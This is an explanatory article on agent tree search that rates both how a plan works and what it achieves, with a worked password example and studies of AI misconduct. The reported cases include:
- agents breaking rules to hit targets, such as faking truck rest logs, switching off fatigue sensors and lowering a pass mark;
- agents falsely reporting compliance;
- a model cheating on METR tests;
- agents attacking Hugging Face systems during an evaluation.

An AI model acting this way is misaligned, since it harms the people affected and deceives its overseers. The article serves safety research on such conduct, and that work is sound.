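# Scoring means as well as results in inference-time search, and training on the rejected branches

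## Searching over actions, and judging the means apart from the result

In inference-time search, an AI system generates several possible courses of action and compares them before it answers or acts. Most such systems rank the candidates by the result they expect, such as whether code will pass its tests or an online order will go through. In a smaller body of work, the system also gives each candidate a second rating for how it reaches its result, and it demotes or discards plans that would succeed by deception, unauthorised access or rule-breaking.

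Developers can also use the rejected plans for training. They can pair one with a better continuation from the same point and train the model on the pair, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen continuation relative to the rejected one. A judgement about means can therefore guide both search and training, but a mistake lasts much longer in training. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a score in search as a transient signal that steers one attempt at one problem without changing the model's parameters. In training, the score changes the parameters and so affects later problems too. A scorer that wrongly passes a forbidden step during search spoils one decision, but if developers train on the same verdict, the model may learn to take that step.

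### How a language-model agent searches

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser or a mail account, and works on a task over many steps. Without search, it picks an action, observes the result, and picks the next, and an early mistake tends to affect later steps. With search, it treats the task as a tree. Each node is a state, roughly the task plus everything the agent has done and seen so far. Each link is an action, and a branch is a sequence of steps, finished or unfinished. Designs differ in how much a node holds. In the systems that Wei and colleagues survey, a node can be a single step, a partial line of reasoning, or a complete solution that the next node rewrites. Smaller nodes allow more precise feedback but make the tree larger.

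Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, describe the usual setup, in which a policy model proposes actions from the current state and a value model rates the states. Often one language model does both, with different prompts. The search extends the state with the best rating and repeats. Because an unpromising step may lead to a good state, the search also passes scores from later states back up the tree, a process called the backup. In Mendes and Ritter's version, a state's value is the highest value among the states one action ahead, multiplied by a discount factor. Other systems average the values of everything the search has tried below that state. When the search budget runs out, the agent acts on the best branch it has found.

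Best-first search keeps a list of unexplored states, ordered by score, and always takes the top one. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies this to web tasks. A prompted multimodal model serves as the value model, estimating the expected success of the task from the current state on a scale from 0 to 1. The search takes the top state, scores it, picks five candidate actions, carries each one out and adds the resulting states to the list with their parent's score. It then repeats with the state that now ranks highest. It stops when a score passes a threshold or when it has examined twenty states, and returns to the best state it found. This raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on working imitations of real websites. Those percentages are now out of date, but the procedure is less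 dated because Koh and colleagues designed it to work with most existing agents.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, relies on repeated trials more than on a single rating. Each round walks down the tree from the root, adds new steps at the end of the path, plays one of them through to a finish (a rollout) and writes the result back into every node on the path. On the way down the search has to choose between a child node with a good record and a child it has hardly tried. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, who brought the method to language agents under the name LATS, use the standard rule for this, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"):

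UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

Here s is the child under consideration and p is its parent. V(s) is the average return of the rounds that went through s, so this term favours what has worked. N(s) counts the visits to s, and N(p) counts the visits to the parent. The fraction is large when the search has passed through the parent often and has seldom chosen this child, so a neglected option slowly gains a bonus, and the logarithm keeps that bonus from growing fast. The weight w sets how much exploration counts against past success. At w = 0 the rule always takes the child with the best record. After a round that ends with return r, each node on the path gets a new average,

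V(s) = ( V_old(s) · (N(s) − 1) + r ) / N(s)

where N(s) already includes the new visit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 to 200 rounds as a typical budget, after which the agent takes the most-visited child of the root.

The search systems of Koh and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues both try candidate actions in the environment and then go back. Zhou and colleagues point out that going back is easy in many language tasks, because one can restore the earlier text. But restoring text does not unsend an email or erase a login that a server has recorded. This matters for judging means, because the search can commit a violation while it is still comparing options, unless it runs in a copy of the environment or has a model predict the consequences.

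### Three ways to get a report

In a hypothetical case, an agent has to get a quarterly report for its user and has found three plans.

Plan A is to ask the supplier who wrote the report. The supplier may not answer in time, so the chance of success is 0.60. Plan B is to log in with a colleague's password, which the agent found in an old message, and download the report from the colleague's folder. This works with probability 0.95. Logging in this way is a violation, meaning a step that is unacceptable whatever result it brings, because nobody has authorised the agent to use that account. Plan C is to ask the colleague for access first and then download the report from the same folder. The colleague may be away or may refuse, so the chance of success is 0.80. Neither A nor C contains a violation.

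A search that looks only at outcomes picks B, so the agent logs in as its colleague. Monte Carlo tree search may take some time to settle on B. Suppose that after thirty rounds, A has three successes in five visits, B has nineteen in twenty, and C has four in five. With the exploration weight w = 1, the UCT values are 1.42 for A, 1.36 for B and 1.62 for C, so the next round goes to C, which has a decent record and few visits. With w = 0.2, the values are 0.76, 1.03 and 0.96, so the next round goes to B. The exploration weight changes how soon B pulls ahead, but given enough rounds, B's higher average draws most of the visits at either setting.

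The backup can spread the error to earlier steps. Suppose the agent finds the password only if it first reads through the colleague's old messages. When each state takes the value of its best successor, the state with the messages open gets B's 0.95, less the discount. Searching the messages for passwords then looks like a promising first step, although nothing in the task calls for it.

### Correct, useful, acceptable

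Many search systems already rate steps as well as results, but people use the phrase "process score" for ratings of different properties. A step may be correct, meaning that the algebra follows or the command does what the agent takes it to do; useful, meaning that it raises the chance of a good result; or acceptable, meaning that the agent is permitted to do it. A step can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a lucky guess can be useful without being correct, and a true lemma may lead nowhere.

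| Plan | Are the steps correct? | Are they useful? | Are they acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask the supplier | Yes | Least (0.60) | Yes |
| B: use the colleague's password | Yes | Most (0.95) | No |
| C: ask the colleague first | Yes | In between (0.80) | Yes |

Plan B scores well on correctness, because the password is valid and the folder is the right one, and it scores highest on usefulness. Only an acceptability rating would lower its score.

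The step scores in the search literature mostly rate correctness or usefulness. Zhou and colleagues prompt the language model to reason about a state and then score the "correctness of the trajectory". They combine this score with a self-consistency score and describe the result as a measure of progress on the task. The value model of Koh and colleagues estimates only success. Wei and colleagues distinguish the likelihood that a partial solution leads to a correct answer from the immediate reward of a single action, and they discuss process reward models, which developers train to score partial solutions step by step. They also describe AlphaLLM, a system that uses a weighted sum of an estimate of long-term value, a step-level reward and an outcome-level reward. Although this sum includes scores for steps as well as outcomes, Wei and colleagues explain that such sums balance step quality,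 long-term potential and final correctness, and Plan B could score highly on all three.

A language model might give a lower score for using a borrowed password even if the prompt mentions only correctness, but relying on this would be unwise. The search receives a single number, which doesn't show whether the score is low because the login is forbidden or because it may fail.

### Supervising process instead of outcomes

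The argument for judging how a system works, as well as its results, is older than these search systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun made an influential version of it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit. They describe it as a reframing of well-known difficulties with almost no new ideas, and credit anything new mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

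Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end on some measure of final results. For a process-based system, they divide the task into pieces that a person can understand, and supervise the reasoning steps directly. The post gives two reasons to prefer process-based systems. First, many important tasks have no outcome to learn from within a useful time. For example, nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects was right. Second, a measure of outcomes is only a proxy for what people want. If a capable system can raise the measure more easily by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, it eventually will under enough optimisation.

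Among Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples, the business adviser comes closest to a search with two scores. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns after the fact, while a process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, with AI tools helping the supervisor examine them. They also describe a mixture, in which the adviser imitates decisions that people chose in advance and uses predicted long-term metrics only to choose between actions that look about equally good. In the case of the quarterly report, the supervisor would reject B, and the predicted metrics would then favour C over A.

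Their notion of process is broad. They gloss it as whether something is "structurally the right thing to do", and their longest example is a literature review in which the reader searches for studies, discards those with a high risk of bias and synthesises the rest. This is mostly about sound reasoning, and it covers whether the steps are acceptable only if the supervisor cares about that. Their safety argument also depends on keeping the optimisation of outcomes small, so a search that still ranks its plans partly by outcome scores, such as 0.95 against 0.80, does not get the full benefit. They acknowledge that training the whole system on a given metric can almost always improve that metric, but the components then lose the separate meanings that made them checkable.

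### Preferences about what happens on the way

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) arrived at a two-score planner while working on a different problem, how to make an AI corrigible. In his narrow sense, a corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, and neither resists nor tries to persuade them to press the switch. Theorists had looked for a utility function over future states of the world that would produce this behaviour, but in Byrnes's reading they had not found one. He suspects they failed because they considered only future states.

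A preference over future states ranks courses of action by the state of the world afterwards, especially long afterwards. Other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This wastes money if the customer only cares which pizza they end up with, but a customer who enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen is getting cheap entertainment.

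He proposes a planner that gives each candidate plan two ratings. In his stock example, an AI that makes paperclips rates how well a plan fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two ratings, by a weighted average or something more complicated, and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because if the второй idea were only that humans will ultimately wind up in control, a plan could rate well by taking control away from them now and handing it back much later. An agent that uses the colleague's password today and gets permission next week has done something similar on a small scale.

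Byrnes himself asks how an AI would learn such a concept and what would happen in strange situations where the concept breaks down. He calls this an important, hard and open question, and suggests that the planner might deduct points from plans where the concept breaks down, or ask a person. He also considers whether the AI might rewrite itself to drop the control rating. He replies that a plan to do so would score badly on that rating, but grants that this does not cover an AI that drops it by accident. He also accepts that a planner which cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also rates control. In the report example, choosing C over B lowers the chance of success by 0.15.

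Commenters on the post disputed the distinction. One objected that a preference about how events unfold is still a preference about consequences in the physical world, and so is as consequentialist as any other. Another saw nothing special in wanting humans to remain in control, since this is just a preference that they be in control at every future moment. Byrnes had originally contrasted future states with "trajectories", but dropped the word because it confused readers. He also draws on an earlier post by Rohin Shah to point out that any behaviour fits some preference over complete histories of the universe. Saying that an agent has preferences about means therefore rules nothing out unless those preferences are specified.

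The objection seems right as a point of classification, since using a password is an event in the world and disliking that event is a preference about the world. But for someone building a planner, it still matters what the score takes as input. When B and C succeed, the agent ends up with the same file. A function of that end state alone must give both the same score, while a function of the whole path can separate them. The state can also include the path, as in LATS, where each node contains the full sequence of actions and observations. A score for states could then cover means as well, provided that the scorer reads the record and the prompt asks about it. The value model of Koh and colleagues estimates success from the task instruction and the screenshots, with no separate list of the agent's actions.

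The distinction based on timing also withstands the objection. In a reply to the comments, Byrnes explained that an agent which cares about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has preferences purely over future states by his definition. The distinction depends on whether the agent gives much weight to moments during the course of action when it decides. If it does, a later apology need not make up for the login.

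However, the distinction does not protect against hard optimisation. A planner that maximises a combined score will look for plans that the scorer rates highly for control, and those may include plans that nobody intended. One commenter expected that a simple product of the two ratings would have undesirable maxima, and that a planner strong enough to be useful would reach them. Earlier in the same exchange, Byrnes had said he meant the post to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to argue that he had a plan that would work. He had also said he was somewhat more sceptical of the direction than he had been two years before.

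According to another comment relevant to Plan C, whether you can turn an AI off depends on what would happen if you wanted to, and no record of what did happen can settle that. If a score only rewards a match between pressing the switch and shutting down, the AI has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. Similarly, a score that rewards "the colleague granted access" gives the agent a reason to badger or mislead the colleague until they grant it. Plan C is acceptable because the colleague could have refused and the agent would then have left the folder alone. A branch in which the colleague says yes doesn't show this. A search tree might show it if the search also simulates the refusal and the scorer checks what the agent does next, but none of the search systems described above makes that check.

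## How often agents reach the right result by the wrong means

Many agent benchmarks check only whether the final state of a database or a set of files matches the correct one, so an agent that fetched the quarterly report with the colleague's password would get full marks.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these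 figures robust.

### Successful customer service, checked for procedure

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how many successes also pass a check on procedure. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop or an airline. The agent must follow a written policy and has tools that read and change a database. The agents ran on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and attempted each task four times.

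There are four consistency checks. Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the policy, and policy faithfulness compares what the agent tells the customer about the policy with its text. Execution consistency compares what the agent claims to have done with its actual tool calls. Data faithfulness compares the facts and figures it passes on with what the tools returned. Two more checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each check gives 1 or 0, and Cao and colleagues multiply all six by the benchmark's own success score, so a success that fails any check scores zero. They call this a "corrupt success". GPT-5 judged all six checks using the policy, the reference solution and the whole transcript.

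| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail: Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Retail: Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Airline: GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline: Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline: Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, the checks reverse the order of Mistral and Kimi. They also lower GPT-5's reliability, as the share of retail tasks on which it succeeded in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24% once every attempt also had to pass the checks. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar figure for a web-agent benchmark, where the rate of completion within policy averages less than two-thirds of the nominal completion rate.

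Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. This check doesn't measure how many corrupt successes the judge missed.

Many of the 131 cases involve plain mistakes. One agent told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m., and another quoted a total of $282 when the tools implied $542. These steps are incorrect but not forbidden. Fifty of the 131 cases failed the policy-compliance check, which comes closest to measuring acceptability. Some of these failures are serious, such as cancelling a booking for a reason the policy does not accept, while others are needless transfers to a human agent.

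In one GPT-5 case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still called her a Gold member in its summary for a human colleague. The benchmark gave full reward because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. Cao and colleagues treat this as a failure to use what the agent had read, but the summary would mislead the colleague whether or not the error was deliberate. Their formula scores both this case and a misquoted baggage allowance as zero. They list this equal scoring as a limitation and suggest weighting failures by risk.

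### Broken rules of unequal weight

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a more pronounced case of the same problem. It introduces AgentPex, a tool that turns an agent's instructions into a list of checkable rules, then checks the record of each run against them. AgentPex uses GPT-5 mini for both steps. The test covered 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

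Most of the recorded breaches were formal. The instructions forbid the agent to send the customer text and call a tool in the same message, and this breach accounts for 449 of the 723 instances recorded across all 140 Claude runs, successful or not. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a customer asks the agent to cancel two duplicate flights. The agent cancels the right ones, but it combines text with a tool call four times, does not check the bookings afterwards, and breaks a rule against subjective comments by remarking that the itinerary now makes more sense. It does not deceive anyone or exceed its access.

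In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity, as it was required to do. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude did this. Yet o4-mini scored highest for following the prescribed order of steps, with 80.6 out of 100 against 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. Anyone choosing between the models on that score would have picked the one with the most worrying breach.

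The rate at which agents break procedure is a poor estimate of how often they use objectionable means. It depends partly on the number of rules. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps for the airline agent, and breaking any one of them is enough to mark a run as a violation. The rate also counts breaches of format rules together with breaches of rules that protect people. Sharma and colleagues ask where developers should draw the line between binding commands and advice, and they warn that too many minor alerts would wear developers out. They add that one mistake can count twice when two extracted rules overlap. The rate can also be too low, because an agent's instructions may have no rule about using a colleague's password, and a run that used one would then not be counted.

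A search that pruned every branch with any breach would have discarded 48 of the 58 successful Claude runs, many of them probably over formalities.

### Agents under pressure to reach a target

Agents in these customer-service tests could usually finish the job properly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) instead presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety constraint. The agent works through a multi-step task at a command line. Nearly half of the scenarios concern healthcare, and the rest come from fields such as logistics and finance. Li, Fung and colleagues first released the benchmark in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

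Each scenario has two versions. The incentivised version states the target and what depends on it, and leaves the method to the agent. The mandated version orders the agent to achieve the result regardless of the data. Some scenarios also include deliberately weak checks, to see whether the agent will exploit them. In one, the agent manages trucks carrying vaccines. Its instructions require it to follow safety regulations strictly and keep the on-time rate above 98%, but enforcing the drivers' rest periods would make 38 trucks late. The instructions also mention that the compliance system only checks that the log contains rest entries. One agent wrote false entries for all 47 trucks and switched off the sensors that monitor fatigue.

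GPT-5.1-Chat scored each run from 0 to 5 based on its full history, and Li and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as a violation. Three other models scored the same runs. Any two judges agreed on whether a run was a violation for about 88% to 94% of runs.

| Model | Violations overall | Incentivised | Mandated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 11.4% | 15.0% | 7.7% |
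| Llama-4-Maverick | 33.8% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 36.7% | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.7% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 38.8% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.6% | 35.9% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 46.2% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 48.1% | 42.1% | 53.8% |
| Minimax-M2 | 48.8% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 71.4% | 71.8% | 71.1% |

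All twelve models date from 2025, and the scenarios were built around a conflict, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The incentivised column is the most relevant to a search that ranks branches by outcome, because there the target rewards a violation that nobody ordered. In 45 of the 470 pairs of runs, the agent stayed below the threshold when ordered to secure the result but crossed it when it had only the incentive. Minimax-M2, for example, refused an order to bill for more serious conditions than patients had, calling it fraud. Under financial pressure alone, it billed that way and described this as maximising reimbursement.

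Greater capability didn't reliably reduce violations. The larger gpt-oss model committed violations in 11 cases where the smaller one did not, and the reverse happened in 4. In one of the 11, the smaller model got stuck on procedural errors, while the larger one lowered the pass mark until the result passed.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer set of models. In each of its 97 office scenarios, the agent cannot finish the task without changing something it must leave alone, such as a payment that still lacks an approval. Program code detects violations by checking the tool logs and the final state for changes to the protected item. When the rule appeared in an internal document, twelve open models broke it in 32.2% of runs on average. The rate rose to 43.6% when the software running the agent added an instruction to keep going until the task was finished. When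 the user stated the same rule in the request, the rates were 4.7% without that instruction and 8.5% with it. Among individual models told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

Few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In runs with the instruction to keep going, the agent had the rule on screen before it first used a work tool in 98.3% of the document-rule violations. Lee and colleagues also had a language model read a sample of transcripts, and in 87 of 98 such violations the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before it acted. In a sample of 178 violations, covering both document rules and user-stated rules, the agent falsely claimed compliance in its final report in 60 cases and disclosed the violation in only 67. A step scorer therefore needs the record of actions, because the agent's summary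 may leave out the step that broke the rule.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. It also found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope.

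### A model as the scorer of its own steps

Li and colleagues also had each model evaluate the runs in which it had committed a violation, to test whether it would classify its own conduct as unethical. Together, the twelve models classified 258 of 363 violations (71%) as unethical. The share ranged from 48% for Llama-4-Maverick to 94% for Grok-4.1-Fast, excluding Claude-Opus-4.5, which had only one violation to judge and classified it as unethical.

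Li and colleagues call this "deliberative misalignment" and conclude that models knowingly choose to do wrong. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the test shows, because the evaluation prompt presents the finished run and asks directly about unethical behaviour, so a model may notice something that played no part in its planning. Still, some agents wrote openly in their reasoning about faking logs, and agents in the *Unfinished-Bench* runs copied out the rules, so simple ignorance is unlikely in many cases.

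The finding is a reason to use a separate call during search to check whether each step is acceptable. A model that proposes using the colleague's password may well reject that step when asked in a second prompt whether it is permitted.

But a scorer that recognises 71% of violations still leaves many in the tree. If five branches each contained a violation and the scorer missed each one independently with probability 0.29, at least one would get through 82% of the time (1 − 0.71⁵). The true figure could be lower, since a single model may overlook the same kind of violation every time, so its misses are probably not independent. Among the violating branches that got through, the outcome score would then favour the one with the best expected result.

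Judging a step during search may also be harder than judging a finished run. For example, when the agent has only opened the colleague's old messages, the scorer has to score that step before any login has happened.

The recognition rates also leave out false alarms. A model that flagged every run would recognise 100% of its violations, but as a step scorer it would prune Plans A and C along with B. GPT-5.1-Chat flagged 11.4% of its own runs, while three outside judges flagged between 6.3% and 8.9% of them. It was stricter than the outside judges, but some of its extra flags may have been mistaken.

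## How penalties, cost limits and prohibitions combine the two scores

Once a step scorer has rated a set of plans for acceptability, the search still needs a rule for combining that rating with the outcome score. It can subtract a penalty from plans that contain a violation, limit the number of violations it expects to commit, or remove violating plans before it compares outcomes. The rules differ in how far a better chance of success can make up for a violation. For the three ways of getting the quarterly report, they lead to these choices:

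| Rule | Choice | Chance of success | Chance of using the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score only | B | 0.95 | 1 |
| Penalty of 0.10 | B | 0.95 | 1 |
| Penalty of 0.20 | C | 0.80 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.20, multiplied by a violation probability of 0.3 | B | 0.95 | 1 |
| Limit of 0.1 expected violations | B one time in ten, otherwise C | 0.815 | 0.1 |
| Prohibition | C | 0.80 | 0 |

### Penalties

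*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested a penalty rule on agents that play text adventures. The agents were far weaker than current ones, but the experiment is still useful because it compares several versions of the rule.

The test suite consists of 25 games by Infocom, a company of the 1980s. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked the morally significant events, with a severity from 1 to 3. Theft counts as 2, for example, and murder as 3. The games' own scoring is a poor guide to conduct, since 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert walkthroughs are immoral by these labels. In the agent, a language model proposes actions and a second network estimates Q(s,a), the game reward to expect after action a in state s. The agent then prefers actions with a high value of

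Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · 1[immorality(a) > τ]

A separate language model rates the immorality of the action. The term in square brackets equals 1 when this rating exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty γ to 10, which in these games effectively bans any action rated above the threshold.

They also tried a graded version, which multiplies γ by the rating, and a version that subtracts 0.5 from the game reward for each immoral action, so that the penalty becomes part of the agent's training. Two more versions used the students' labels instead of the rating model, to show what a perfect scorer would achieve. Immorality here is the total severity of the immoral actions in an episode.

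| Version | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Graded penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Penalty in the game reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty with threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the game reward, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on the choice of action, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64% reduction in immorality for the penalty with a threshold, but the averages in their table give 39%. Most of the remaining immorality came from the rating model's mistakes, since perfect labels removed nearly all of it. The penalty barely reduced the agents' progress, but they completed less than 4% of the games, so they seldom reached a point where progress required wrongdoing. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality score of 14.12. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about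 cases like Plan B, where the violation raises the chance of success.

In the report example, suppose the scorer flags B and passes A and C. B then scores 0.95 − γ, and C stays at 0.80. B falls below C once γ exceeds 0.15 and below A once γ exceeds 0.35.

The penalty must be larger when the scorer is uncertain. If it gives the login a probability of only 0.3 of being a violation, and the search multiplies γ by that probability, B scores 0.95 − 0.3γ, and γ must exceed 0.50 for the agent to choose C over B. If the scorer also gives C a probability of 0.1, γ must exceed 0.75. A developer could choose a much larger γ to be safe, but above 2, C scores below 0.60 and the agent switches to A, which lowers its chance of success by 0.20 because of a 10% doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the poor results of the graded penalty to this kind of noise. A threshold removes the penalty for small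 doubts, but with τ = 0.5 it also removes the penalty for a login rated 0.3, however large γ is.

The right size for γ also depends on the scale of the outcome score. If that score is a probability, two plans' scores can differ by at most 1, so a penalty above 1 on a violation that is certain to occur works as a ban. But many searches add up rewards or multiply the chance of success by its value, so the gap can be larger. If the report is worth 10 points, B scores 9.5 and C scores 8, and a penalty of 10 rules out B. If the report is worth 100 points, they score 95 and 80, and after the same penalty B still leads by 85 to 80. A large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty, so developers need to know the largest gain a violation could bring.

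The weighted average that Byrnes suggested for his two ratings has the same weakness. If an acceptable plan is rated 1 for acceptability and B is rated 0, B scores higher overall whenever the outcome score has more than about 87% of the weight. Developers can at least examine such trade-offs by varying the strength of the rule. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) does this for agents in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark's text games, adjusting a parameter α to see how much reward the agent loses for each reduction in ethical violations.

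### Limits on expected violations

Instead of setting a price for violations, developers can decide how many to tolerate. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, define it by a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward and a separate cost for each transition. A policy π gives the probability of each next action after any history of states and actions. Without discounting, the task is to

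maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ Δ

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over the policy's possible runs, and Δ is the limit. In the report example, the reward is 1 for obtaining the report and the cost is 1 for each violation, so the second sum counts violations.

If Δ is 0.1, the optimal choice among the three plans under this rule is to use B in one run out of ten and C in the rest. This succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.815, compared with 0.80 for C alone. Over a thousand runs, the agent would log in as its colleague a hundred times and obtain fifteen more reports.

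Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, describe a common way of solving such problems, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ as a price per unit of cost:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ reward(π) − λ · (cost(π) − Δ) ]

For a fixed λ, the inner maximisation is a penalty rule. The outer minimisation adjusts λ, raising it while the best policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while that policy stays below. In the example, the agent always prefers B when λ is below 0.15 and always prefers C when it is above. At 0.15 the two tie, and the expression reaches its minimum of 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.815, the value of the mixture. However, λ alone does not determine how often the agent should choose B. A search that takes the plan with the highest score would switch between always and never using the password as λ crosses 0.15.

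Lee, Kim, Poupart and Kim (2018) built this method into a tree search called cost-constrained Monte Carlo planning (CC-MCP), which updates λ after every round using the current estimate of cost at the root. Parthasarathy and colleagues object that CC-MCP needs many rounds to find the right λ, explores unsafe branches in the meantime, and tends to be too cautious. CC-MCP also estimates costs with the same fast, inaccurate model it uses for planning.

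C-MCTS moves cost estimation to an earlier training phase, in which several neural networks learn in a detailed simulator to predict the future cost of an action. When the search extends a branch, it adds the cost of the steps already on the path to the predicted cost of the new action, and prunes the action if the total exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.1, it would prune B, whose cost is 1, and choose C, whose cost is 0. But it would keep a plan with a predicted cost of 0.08, which is under the limit.

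On Rocksample, a planning problem in which an agent judges the quality of rocks with an imperfect sensor, C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-MCP and exceeded the cost limit in fewer episodes. C-MCTS discards a cost prediction and keeps the action when its networks' predictions differ too much. When Parthasarathy and colleagues allowed only very small differences, the search discarded most of the predictions and the average cost rose above the limit. The method also did worse when the training simulator overstated the sensor's accuracy, because the networks had learned to rely too heavily on the readings.

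Kurečka and colleagues argue that both CC-MCP and RAMCP, a method that Chatterjee and colleagues published in 2018, incorrectly update the remaining cost limit after each action. In their counterexample for CC-MCP, the limit is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. A cost of 1 is unavoidable in the first state, which contributes 0.5 to the expected cost and uses up the whole limit. The agent should therefore incur no cost in the second state. But CC-MCP keeps the limit at 0.5 there too, and the agent incurs an expected cost of 0.5. The total expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

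Threshold UCT avoids this by storing a list of achievable pairs of cost and reward at each node, called a Pareto curve. It drops any pair that another pair or a mixture of pairs can beat. In the report example, A gives (0, 0.60), B gives (1, 0.95) and C gives (0, 0.80), so A drops out. The search then mixes the pairs just below and just above the limit so that the expected cost equals the limit, which gives the one-in-ten mixture of B and C. After an action, it divides the allowance among the possible outcomes according to the costs it has planned for each. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, if some policy can meet the limit, enough search rounds will keep the expected cost from exceeding it by more than a margin chosen in advance, however small.

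They compared the three algorithms on mazes with gold and traps, and on a simulated vehicle that accepts maintenance jobs in Manhattan and incurs a cost when it arrives late. They ran each setting 300 times and averaged the cost. In Manhattan, with the most time to search, the average cost stayed within the limit in 94% of settings for CC-MCP, 75% for Threshold UCT and 25% for RAMCP. CC-MCP stayed within the limit so often because it refused almost all the jobs, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. A statistical test put Threshold UCT's true cost no more than 0.05 above the limit in essentially every setting. RAMCP builds its tree by reward alone and considers costs only when it picks an action. In the report example, such a search would spend most of its rounds on B and learn little about C.

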